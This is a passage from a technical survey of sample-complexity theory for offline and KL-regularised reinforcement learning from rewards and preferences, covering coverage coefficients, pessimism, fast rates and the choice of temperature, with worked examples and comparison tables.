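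If the transitions are unknown, a similar algorithm also assumes the least favourable transition model that fits the data. This adds a term of order $Hr_{\max}/\sqrt n$ to the sub-optimality bound, multiplied by a coverage coefficient for transitions and a complexity factor. The coverage coefficient depends only on coverage at single steps, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

FREEHAND's search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general. Kang and Oh describe it as three nested optimisation problems when the transitions are unknown. Their method, APPO, penalises its adversary for departing from the fitted reward and needs no explicit confidence set. Its guarantee still assumes that $C_{\text{traj}}$ is finite.

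Pessimism is harder to apply to comparisons of single actions. Zhu and colleagues point out that such data give confidence bounds for $Q^*$, whereas a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ it considers. Zhan and colleagues instead use the plain estimate and assume that few states have a second action almost as good as the best. The data must also cover the states that the optimal policy visits. In those states, the distribution of the first action in each pair must cover the optimal action, and the distribution of the second must cover all actions. Data collectors can usually meet the last condition by choosing the second action at random.

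### When per-step coverage is not enough

Zhan and colleagues prove that a small $C_{\text{step}}$ does not guarantee learning from trajectory comparisons, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Their hard problem has one state and two actions, $x$ and $y$, and two steps are enough to illustrate it. One possible reward function gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes $x$, and the other gives 1 each time it takes $y$.

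| Actions | Share of the data | Return if $x$ pays | Return if $y$ pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, then $x$ | none | 2 | 0 |
| $x$, then $y$ | half | 1 | 1 |
| $y$, then $x$ | half | 1 | 1 |
| $y$, then $y$ | none | 0 | 2 |

Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so $C_{\text{step}}=2$. But every recorded trajectory returns 1 under both reward functions, so people are equally likely to give either answer, and even the exact returns would not show which function is the true one. Any policy's returns under the two functions add up to 2, and the optimal return is 2 under each. The two gaps therefore also add up to 2, so a learner's expected gap is at least 1 for one of the functions, whatever $n$ is. Recording the reward at each step would identify the true function after one trajectory.

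Their second lower bound concerns problems with $C_{\text{traj}}\le C$. For large $n$, no learner can guarantee an expected gap below a constant times $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$, which matches FREEHAND's dependence on $C_{\text{traj}}$ and $n$ up to logarithmic factors. Zhan and colleagues conclude from the two lower bounds that the dependence on per-trajectory coverage is essential. But the second bound alone does not distinguish the two coefficients, because $C_{\text{step}}$ equals $C_{\text{traj}}$ in its hard problem. For $C\ge2$, the data in that problem consist of one trajectory that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. The argument for requiring per-trajectory coverage with additive rewards therefore depends on the two-step example.

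### When per-step coverage is enough

That example depends on the second action always being the opposite of the first, which is unusual. A single Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state and step alone, could not produce such data. If it sometimes takes $x$ then $y$ and sometimes $y$ then $x$, it also takes the same action twice in some episodes, and comparing those episodes shows which action earns more reward.

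Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that per-step coverage is enough when all trajectories come independently from one Markov policy and the return is a sum of rewards. A short calculation shows why. Let $\mu$ now be the data policy, let $f_h(s,a)=r_h^*(s,a)-r_h(s,a)$ be the error of a candidate reward, and let $S$ be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Let $g_h(s)$ be the expected sum of the errors from step $h$ onward under $\mu$, with $g_{H+1}=0$, and define

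$$D_h=f_h(s_h,a_h)+g_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-g_h(s_h).$$

These terms add up to $S-\mathbb E_\mu[S]$, because the $g$ terms cancel between steps. Under $\mu$, each $D_h$ has mean zero whatever happened before. Its squares therefore add up, on average, to the variance of $S$, just as the surprises from random transitions did in the previous section. Given $s_h$ and $a_h$, the next state has the same distribution under every policy, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is enough to change the distribution of $D_h$:

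$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[S]-\mathbb E_\mu[S]\big|\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi|D_h|\le\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{C_{\text{step}}\,\mathbb E_\mu[D_h^2]}\le\sqrt{H\,C_{\text{step}}\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(S)}.$$

For two independent trajectories from $\mu$, the mean squared error of the return difference is $2\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(S)$. With $\mu$ as the baseline, FREEHAND's coefficient is therefore at most $\sqrt{HC_{\text{step}}/2}$. In the one-state problem with 50 fair coin tosses, this bound is about 7, while $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$ is about 34 million.

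This calculation requires both assumptions. If the data policy were not Markov, the expected remaining error could depend on the past as well as the current state. If the reward were not a sum, it could not be split into single-step terms.

Jia and colleagues' lemma for changing the distribution of trajectories has a factor of order $H^3C_{\text{step}}$ for squared errors. They use it for data that include the total reward of each trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A least-squares fit over a finite class $\mathcal R$ then satisfies

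$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi)\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every policy $\pi$ at once. One can then fill in the missing rewards and run any offline learning algorithm. Because this method fixes the reward before choosing a policy, its bound depends on the worst coverage of any candidate policy. Jia and colleagues add that pessimism, with a separate reward for each policy, can remove this requirement.

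The result also extends to comparisons and to DPO, with per-step coverage replacing per-trajectory coverage. This can be an exponential improvement in an MDP where many trajectories pass through the same states. For a language model whose state is the whole text, the two coverage coefficients are equal, so there is no improvement.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a bound that requires coverage of the optimal policy only. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly chooses a reward and a value function that make the current policy look poor while fitting the data, and then improves the policy against them. With per-step rewards between 0 and 1 and one noisy total per trajectory, the gap is at most of order

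$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of order $H^2/\sqrt n$ for a problem with deterministic transitions, one state per step and $C_{\text{step}}\le2$. A gap of $\varepsilon$ can therefore require about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when the data include the reward at each step.

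When the feedback consists of comparisons, Ren and Xie's bound has the same main term, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference curve over all returns from 0 to $H$. These constants correspond to $\kappa$, which can grow like $e^H$. Per-step coverage therefore removes one possible exponential factor, but not this one.

The next table sets out the assumptions behind these results.

| Result | Where the trajectories come from | Form of the reward | Conclusion |
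|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, first lower bound | any distribution, including correlated actions | sum over steps | learning can be impossible at $C_{\text{step}}=2$ |
| Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND | any two distributions | any function of the trajectory | bound with $C_{\text{pref}}$, at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$ |
| Jia and colleagues | one Markov policy | sum over steps | bound with $C_{\text{step}}$ of every candidate policy |
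| Ren and Xie, OPAC | one Markov policy | sum over steps | bound with $C_{\text{step}}$ of the optimal policy |
| Ren and Xie, all-success problem | one Markov policy | product over steps | may need about $2^H$ trajectories at $C_{\text{step}}\le2$ |

The assumption of a single Markov policy is easy to violate in practice. If one robot always takes $x$ then $y$ and another always takes $y$ then $x$, each follows a Markov policy, but their combined records are the data in Zhan and colleagues' example. Per-step coverage may therefore not be enough when data are pooled from several policies.

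The last row of the table shows why the reward must be a sum. In the all-success problem, a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds, so almost all trajectories score 0 and give very little information. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, Ren and Xie's lower bound on the expected gap is $\frac14(1-n\,2^{1-H})$. With 30 steps, even 100 million trajectories leave an expected gap of at least 0.20.

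OPAC's guarantee also requires a class of value functions that meets two conditions. For every candidate policy, the class must contain a function that approximately satisfies the policy's Bellman equation under the true reward. The class must also be approximately closed under Bellman backups for every candidate reward and policy, a condition known as Bellman completeness. Weaker conditions may not be enough, even if the data include every reward. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, study a class that contains $Q^*$ and is closed under the optimal Bellman backup. They construct problems with a constant $C_{\text{step}}$ and only four candidate functions. In these problems, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of states grows and the gap between the two first actions shrinks.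 The learner can narrow down $Q^*$ but cannot tell which first action leads to the states where the well-covered final action is best.

### Data from the reference policy

The data for preference training often come from the reference policy itself. The KL penalty then limits how far the penalised optimum $\pi_\beta^*$ can move from the data. With deterministic transitions, the soft Bellman equations give

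$$\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi_\beta^*}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)}=\sum_{h=1}^H\big(Q_{\beta,h}^*(s_h,a_h)-V_{\beta,h}^*(s_h)\big)=r(\tau)-V_{\beta,1}^*(s_1)\le H.$$

The values of the intermediate states cancel and the value at the start is not negative, so $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi_\beta^*)\le e^{H/\beta}$. In the running example at $\beta=0.1$, this bound is about 500 million, but the exact ratio for the best trajectory is $e^{(1.0-0.871)/0.1}\approx3.6$. If a language model's reward for a whole answer lies between 0 and 1, the numerator in the exponent is at most 1, so the bound at $\beta=0.1$ is about 22,000 for an answer of any length.

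This coverage guarantee applies to the penalised optimal policy. The unpenalised optimal policy may take actions that the reference policy never takes, and its coverage coefficient can then be infinite at every temperature. Lowering $\beta$ brings the penalised optimal policy closer to the unpenalised one but weakens the coverage guarantee.

With random transitions, the intermediate values no longer cancel, leaving a sum of differences between the expected and actual value of the next state. A long run of unlucky transitions can make this sum arbitrarily large. Multiplying the largest possible ratios at each step would give a bound, but Andrew Liu notes that an earlier bound of this kind grows like $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$.

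Liu's power law avoids this product. It applies to discounted MDPs, where $H$ is the effective horizon and discounting is treated as a chance $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. For any event $E$, such as reaching a certain state,

$$\Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(E)\ge e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,\Pr_{\pi_\beta^*}(E)^{\,1+6H/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=60H$, an event with probability 1% under the penalised optimum has probability at least 0.6% under the reference policy. At $\beta=6H$, this lower bound falls to 0.006%. Coverage is weaker for rare events, but events that are common under the penalised optimum cannot be arbitrarily rare in the data.

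The proof starts from the logarithm of the trajectory ratio, which consists of the return, the starting value and the surprises from random transitions. The surprises can have a large sum on some trajectories, but their total variance under the penalised optimum is of order $H^2$. This limits the probability of trajectories with very large ratios.

Some power law is unavoidable, as an example with a chain of states shows. At each link, the agent can quit with no reward or go on. Going on leads to a state worth $H$ with probability $1/2$ and otherwise to the next link. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, so it passes each link with probability 0.25. With no discounting, $\beta=H$ and a value of about $0.415H$ at the end of the chain, the penalised optimum goes on 67% of the time and passes each link with probability 0.335. If the chain has 20 links, the penalised optimum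 is about 350 times as likely as the reference policy to reach the end, whereas the bound for deterministic transitions would be $e\approx2.7$. Liu proves that for $\beta\ge H$ the exponent must exceed 1 by an amount proportional to $H/\beta$. For a fixed number $m$ of reachable states, the ratio is at most $e^{(2m-1)H/\beta}$, so it can grow without limit only if the number of states does.

The power law is informative mainly at high temperatures. At $\beta=H/10$, the factor $e^{-2.75H/\beta}$ is about $10^{-12}$, so the guarantee is negligible even for an event that is certain under the penalised optimum. When $\beta\ge1.4H$, the guarantee is enough for a pessimistic learner to succeed without a separate coverage assumption, at sample sizes discussed in the next section. But at these temperatures, the penalised optimum never makes an action more than about twice as likely as the reference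 policy does. Liu's learner also observes rewards rather than comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for leaving the reference policy can be a practical form of pessimism. Liu gives an example in which this fails. In the first state, the reference policy takes a main action with probability $1/2$, and this action leads to a good state 75% of the time. About $n/H$ rare actions share the remaining probability and lead to the good state 50% of the time. Each rare action occurs about once in the data or not at all, so those that reached the good state on their only trial have an estimated success rate of 100%. A learner that solves the penalised problem with the estimated rewards and transitions puts at least half of its probability on these actions. When the temperature $\beta$ is below roughly $H/\log n$, its expected regularised gap is at least $0.09\gamma H$, although the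 data cover the penalised optimum well. A learner that lowers its estimates for rarely seen actions avoids this loss. It is not known whether pessimism is also needed at high temperatures.

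## Obtaining faster rates from the KL penalty

Errors in estimated rewards and values usually shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and most of the bounds so far are proportional to those errors. With a KL penalty, the regularised gap is proportional to the square of the errors once they are small compared with the temperature $\beta$, so the gap can shrink like $1/n$. Halving the bound then takes only twice as much data, instead of four times as much.

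### Why small errors cost their square

In a single decision between two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$, with a uniform reference policy, the penalised optimum takes the better action with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\beta)$. A learner that misjudges the difference by $u$ uses a slightly different probability. The penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small shift in this probability reduces the objective only to second order. The regularised gap is about $\sigma'(\Delta/\beta)\,u^2/(2\beta)$ for small $u$, and at most $u^2/(8\beta)$ for every $u$.

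A learner without a penalty loses nothing unless its error reverses the order of the actions, in which case it loses $\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ can be just below $u$, the worst loss is about $u$. For $u=0.02$ and $\beta=0.1$, the worst loss is 0.0005 with the penalty and 0.02 without it, each measured by its own objective.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) covers any number of actions by using a standard inequality. If two distributions are proportional to exponentials, the KL divergence between them is at most half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. If every estimated value is within $u$ of the truth, the exponents differ by at most $u/\beta$, and the regularised gap is at most $u^2/(2\beta)$.

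### The regularised gap as a divergence between trajectories

With several steps, the regularised gap is $\beta$ times the expected sum of the per-step divergences from $\pi^*_\beta$, as the section on the cost of the KL penalty showed. This sum is also a single divergence between whole trajectories. Let $\mathbb P^\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$. Then for every policy,

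$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P^\pi\,\|\,\mathbb P^{\pi^*_\beta}\big).$$

To prove this, write out the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. Both policies face the same transitions, random or not, so only the action probabilities remain:

$$\log\frac{\mathbb P^\pi(\tau)}{\mathbb P^{\pi^*_\beta}(\tau)}=\sum_{h=1}^H\log\frac{\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi^*_{\beta,h}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

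If we average over the trajectories of $\pi$, the left side becomes the divergence between the trajectory distributions, and the right side becomes the expected sum of the per-step divergences.

In the running example at $\beta=0.1$, the penalised learner follows the better route through B 68% of the time and the better route through A 25% of the time. The penalised optimum follows these routes 4.5% and 90% of the time, respectively. The divergence over all four trajectories is 1.58, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the regularised gap of 0.158.

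### What accumulated errors cost

The divergence is an average over the trajectories of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which the data may cover badly. For a pessimistic learner, whose estimates are never too high, Liu averages over the trajectories of the penalised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$ instead. The Bellman errors $b_h$ of such a learner are never negative. Let $Z=\sum_h b_h(s_h,a_h)$ be the error accumulated along a trajectory, and write $\mathbb E_*$ for averages over the trajectories of $\pi^*_\beta$ and $\hat{\mathbb E}$ for averages over those of $\hat\pi$.

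Dropping the divergence term from the Bellman-error identity for the regularised gap leaves

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E_*Z-\hat{\mathbb E}Z.$$

Call the right-hand side $D_Z$. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds the average of a function under one distribution by its exponential average under another plus the KL divergence between the two. Applied to $-2Z/\beta$, it gives

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\hat{\mathbb E}Z\le\log\mathbb E_*\big[e^{-2Z/\beta}\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{\pi^*_\beta}\big).$$

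By the trajectory identity, the divergence equals $\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)/\beta$, which is at most $D_Z/\beta$. Adding $\frac2\beta\mathbb E_*Z$ to both sides, using $\log y\le y-1$ and collecting the terms in $D_Z$ yields

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)\le D_Z\le\beta\,\mathbb E_*\Big[\frac{2Z}\beta-1+e^{-2Z/\beta}\Big]\le2\,\mathbb E_*\Big[\min\Big\{\frac{Z^2}\beta,\;Z\Big\}\Big].$$

If $\beta=0.1$ and $Z$ is 0.02 on every path, the squared expression gives 0.008 and the linear one gives 0.04. Dropping $\hat{\mathbb E}Z$ from the first inequality gives a tighter linear bound of 0.02, so the squared bound improves on it only when $Z$ is below $\beta/2$.

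The errors in the running example are too large for the squared bound to be useful. Some are positive and others negative, but lowering every estimated reward by 0.1 makes them one-sided without changing the policy. $Z$ is then 0.4 on the best path, four times $\beta$. The first inequality bounds the true regularised gap of 0.158 by 0.262.

### How much data the fast rate takes

A lower bound shows that the change from squared to linear cost is unavoidable. Suppose the data cannot distinguish two problems, one in which an action is better than its alternative by $\Delta$ and one in which it is worse by $\Delta$. The learner has to use the same probability in both. With a uniform reference policy, the two regularised gaps then add up to at least

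$$2\beta\log\cosh\frac{\Delta}{2\beta},$$

which is about $\Delta^2/(4\beta)$ when $\Delta$ is small compared with $\beta$ and nearly $\Delta$ when it is much larger.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a sample size for discounted MDPs in which the learner knows the rewards and can sample transitions from any state and action. In the hard problem, each of two actions leads to a state where, at each step, the agent receives reward 1 and leaves with probability about $1/H$. With $N$ samples per state-action pair, no learner can reliably detect a difference of less than about $1/\sqrt{HN}$ in the probability of staying. The resulting difference in value is about $H^2$ times as large, so $\Delta$ can be $H^{3/2}/\sqrt N$. Squaring $\Delta$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives a gap of order $H^3/(\beta N)$.

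Planning with the estimated transitions achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. For $K$ state-action pairs (not to be confused with the divergence $K(\pi)$), a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{KH^3}{\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta)}$$

samples, plus a minimum of order $KH$. The matching lower bound holds when $\varepsilon$ is below a constant times $\min(H,H^2/\beta)$. For $\varepsilon<\beta$ the dependence is $1/\varepsilon$, and for $\varepsilon>\beta$ it is the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$.

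Summing the worst squared error at every step would give $H^4$, but the errors at successive steps obey a common Bellman equation, so they cannot all be at their worst together. The remaining $H^3$ comes from returning to the same uncertain transition many times. In simulations, the loss in the fast regime grew like $H^{3.02}$. With each loop replaced by a chain of distinct states, the calculated leading constant grew like $H^{2.06}$.

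For one-step problems with fixed data from the reference policy, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. With $C$ as the coverage of the penalised optimum, the gap after $n$ observed rewards is of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{KC}{\beta n},\;\sqrt{\frac{KC}{n}}\Big\}.$$

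Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast rate starts only after about $KC/\beta^2$ samples, which is 400,000 for $K=1{,}000$ pairs, $C=4$ and $\beta=0.1$. The number of actions matters because the penalised optimum takes every action that the reference policy takes, so a learner must estimate all their rewards well. Even when $\beta$ is very small, the penalised optimum divides its probability among tied best actions in proportion to the reference policy. Ji and colleagues use problems with many such ties to prove the lower bound for weak penalties.

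### Pessimistic soft value iteration

In an MDP with fixed data, coverage and the horizon both enter. Liu proves that for some problems with $C\ge4$ and sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, every learner needs at least of order

$$\frac{KCH^3}{\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta)}$$

observations to achieve an expected regularised gap of $\varepsilon$. Each observation records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The pairs come from a fixed distribution.

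The learner behind the upper bound, pessimistic soft value iteration, works as follows:

1. For every state-action pair, count its $m$ observations and compute the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. Start with any estimated values and compute a new Q-value for each pair: the average reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, minus a penalty for uncertainty. Keep the result between 0 and $H$, and assign 0 to pairs that never occur in the data.
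3. Compute each state's value from its Q-values using the soft maximum, and repeat until the values settle.
4. Return the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat Q/\beta}$.

The simpler of two possible penalties is of order $H/\sqrt m$. The other is, up to logarithmic factors, the larger of $4\hat\sigma/\sqrt m$ and $16H/m$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed reward plus discounted next value. Using the larger term instead of the sum ensures that the repeated updates converge.

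With high probability the penalty exceeds the estimation error at every pair in the data, so the Bellman errors there lie between zero and twice the penalty, and the squared-error bound applies. With the simpler penalty, about $H$ steps contribute $H/\sqrt m$ each, so $Z$ is of order $H^2/\sqrt m$ and the gap is of order $H^4/(\beta m)$. The penalty based on the standard deviation reduces the gap by a factor of $H$, because the variances of the next values add up to only about $H^2$ along a path. The required sample size is then $KCH^3/(\beta\varepsilon)$, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

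Liu proves a bound with a factor of $H^3$ for $\beta\ge1.4H$. The same factor holds at smaller $\beta$ once every relevant pair has at least order $H$ observations, up to logarithms. The simpler penalty gives a bound with $H^4$ at every temperature. In a simulated family of problems where the theory predicts growth like $H^3$ and $H^2$ for the two penalties, the measured exponents were 3.06 and 2.16. A learner with no penalty for uncertainty did better than both on this family, so the experiment does not show that pessimism is necessary.

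The condition $\beta\ge1.4H$ is restrictive. With the running example's two steps as the effective horizon, $\beta$ would have to be at least 2.8. At $\beta=2.8$, the penalised optimum would earn 0.737, barely more than the 0.725 of the fair-coin policy. The learned policy would therefore converge quickly, but to one that hardly improves on the reference. Liu also notes that the constants are so large that, at the simulated sample sizes, the bounds exceed the loss from returning the reference policy.

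If the data come from the reference policy itself, the power law for coverage can replace the assumption about $C$. For $\beta\ge1.4H$, the required number of transitions is then of order

$$H\left(\frac{KH^3}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{1+6H/\beta},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 5.3 at $\beta=1.4H$, 2 at $\beta=6H$ and 1.1 at $\beta=60H$. Some increase over the fixed-data rate is unavoidable, but the extra exponent in Liu's lower bound is at most about $0.14H/\beta$, far below $6H/\beta$.

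### Online learning and Q-learning

A learner that collects its own data does not need a coverage assumption. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimistic learner, which raises its estimates for rarely tried actions and so explores them. Over $T$ episodes, its total regularised shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2d}{\beta}\log(|\mathcal F|\,TH/\delta).$$

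Here $d$ measures how often new observations can contradict the learner's predictions, summed over the steps, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value and bonus functions. As $T$ increases from 1,000 to a million episodes, $\log T$ doubles, while the usual $\sqrt T$ grows about 32-fold.

The proof replaces the penalised optimum with the learned policy one step at a time. Each replacement is a one-step problem and increases the sub-optimality by at most the squared error in the Q-value, divided by $\beta$. That error is at most the expected sum of the later Bellman errors, and squaring the sum over the steps produces the factor $H^2$. The theorem assumes that Q-values lie between 0 and 1. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, dividing the rewards and $\beta$ by $H$ and then converting the result back to the original scale gives $H^4$ instead.

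Q-learning updates the estimate for one state and action at a time, without building a model of the transitions. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse a plain and a pessimistic version on recorded trajectories. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the plain version needs up to

$$\frac{e^{H(H+1)/\beta}\,H^8SAC}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

transitions, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponential alone is about $10^{13}$ for $H=5$ and $\beta=1$. The pessimistic version reduces the requirement to $H^7SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty and never lowering an estimate after an update.

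The improvement comes from how squared errors pass between steps. In the pessimistic version, the squared error at one step is at most $1+5/H$ times the squared error at the next, plus a new statistical error. Over $H$ steps, these factors multiply to at most $e^5\approx148$. Without pessimism, the proof must also compare the learned action probabilities with the optimal ones, which adds factors whose product is $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$. Choosing $\beta$ proportional to $H^2$ would keep this product bounded, but Hao and colleagues point out that the reference policy might then be accurate enough without any data.

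Part of the difference between $H^7$ and Liu's $H^3$ comes from how state-action pairs are counted. Hao and colleagues allow different transitions at each step, so their problem has $K=HSA$ separate pairs and their bound can be written as $H^6KC/(\beta\varepsilon)$.

### What preferences add

The fast rates above for MDPs assume known or observed rewards. Zhao and colleagues prove their results for rewards and write that these extend readily to preferences. If the learner sees only comparisons, the maximum-likelihood bound on squared errors in reward differences contains $\kappa^2$, and dividing the squared error by $\beta$ does not remove this factor. By this bound, learning from comparisons multiplies the required sample size by $\kappa^2$, which is 26 for a reward range of 1 and about 22,500 for a range of 5.

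Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a fast rate from comparisons in one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1. Their learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the penalised optimum for that estimate, without optimism or pessimism. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regularised gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$n\ge\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,\frac{C\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

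In this bound, $C$ measures how well the recorded pairs cover pairs drawn from the reference policy, and $\mathcal G$ is the class of candidate rewards.

The exponential arises for the same reason as in plain Q-learning. No candidate policy changes the reference probability of an action by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and the proof uses this limit in place of pessimism. Wu and colleagues accordingly attribute the exponential to greedy sampling rather than to comparisons. The factor in front of $C$ is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$. In their simulations at $\beta=1$, greedy learning had only slightly higher total regret than optimistic learning.

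Zhang and colleagues avoid pessimism with a different goal, which is to find a policy that no opponent can exploit in a one-step game between two policies. The payoff can be the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Their least-squares learner has an error of order $1/n$ if the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. The proof uses the symmetry of the game, which an ordinary reward-maximisation problem lacks.

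The next table compares these sample sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

| Result | Setting | Feedback | Samples for a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | one step, fixed data | rewards | $KC/(\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta))$ |
| *Sharp Sample Complexity* | MDP, sampling from any pair | known rewards | $KH^3/(\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta))$ |
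| Liu | MDP, fixed data, $\beta\ge1.4H$ | rewards | $KCH^3/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Hao and colleagues, pessimistic version | MDP, recorded trajectories | rewards | $H^7SAC/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | MDP, online, Q-values up to 1 | rewards | $H^2d\log\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ episodes |
| Wu and colleagues | one step, fixed data | preferences | $e^{2/\beta}C\log\lvert\mathcal G\rvert/(\beta\varepsilon)$ |

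### Choosing the temperature

These sample sizes all fall as $\beta$ grows, but the regularisation error rises. The running example shows both effects with the learner's estimates held fixed. Estimation error here is the return lost relative to the penalised optimum.

| $\beta$ | Regularisation error | Estimation error | True gap | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
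| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.263 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.233 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.045 | 0.253 | 0.028 |

The regularised gap keeps falling, while the true gap is smallest for $\beta$ between about 0.1 and 0.2.

To bound the true gap, suppose the regularised gap is at most $a/(\beta n)$, where $a$ collects the factors for coverage, horizon and problem size. Adding the linear bound on the cost of the penalty gives

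$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{a}{\beta n}+\beta K(\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{a/(nK(\pi^*))}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{aK(\pi^*)/n}$. With the optimal temperature, the rate is therefore $1/\sqrt n$ again. For $a=10$ and the example's $K(\pi^*)=1.39$, increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to a million reduces the bound from 0.074 to 0.0074.

Keeping $\beta$ fixed does not solve the problem, because the regularisation error stays constant and even the return lost relative to the penalised optimum can shrink at the slower rate. The following table shows the running example with $\beta=0.1$ as all the errors shrink together.

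| Largest reward error | Regularised gap | Return lost relative to $\pi^*_\beta$ | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.232 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 0.025 | 0.0041 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.00625 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

As the errors become small, halving them divides the regularised gap by about four but the lost return only by about two. At the penalised optimum, a small shift towards better actions raises the return, and the higher penalty exactly offsets the gain. The sum of the two is flat there, but the return alone is not. The trajectory identity gives a general limit on the lost return. Returns lie between 0 and $H$, so Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the square root of the divergence, implies

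$$J(\pi^*_\beta)-J(\hat\pi)\le H\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)}{2\beta}}.$$

A regularised gap of order $1/n$ thus guarantees that the lost return is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The average lost return over many datasets can be smaller, because errors that are equally likely to favour better and worse actions cancel to first order, but a pessimistic learner's deliberate underestimates do not cancel.

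A clear difference in value between the best action and the others can still make the true gap shrink quickly, with or without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the true gap is zero once every estimate of $Q^*$ is off by less than half the smallest action gap, because the learner then chooses an optimal action in every state.

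## Complete bounds for five learning methods

Which error dominates a complete bound depends on what people judge and who collects the data. One method below learns from recorded choices, two from comparisons of trajectories, one from conversations that the learner generates, and one from duels between single actions.

### Learning from observed choices

Li and colleagues' method, DCPPO (Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization), learns from $n$ recorded trajectories of one person's behaviour. In the choice model described earlier, the person takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_h(s,a)}$, where

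$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\gamma_{\text p}\,\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h(s,a).$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's policy and $\gamma_{\text p}$ the person's own discount factor, which the learner must know. The algorithm has three stages:

1. For each step, find the action values $\hat Q_h$ under which the recorded choices are most likely. Average them under the fitted choice probabilities to get $\hat V_h$.
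2. Recover the reward at each step by regressing $\hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)-\gamma_{\text p}\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ on features of the state and action.
3. Plan backwards with the recovered rewards, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty at every step.

The exponential factor arises in the first stage. Maximum likelihood estimates the choice probabilities with a mean squared error of order $1/n$ and no exponential. To get from probabilities to values, the learner takes logarithms, and $\log p$ changes at rate $1/p$. The values lie between 0 and $H$, so the probability of an unattractive action can be as small as about $e^{-H}$. A small error in that probability can then become an error $e^H$ times as large in the value. For the squared error, this gives

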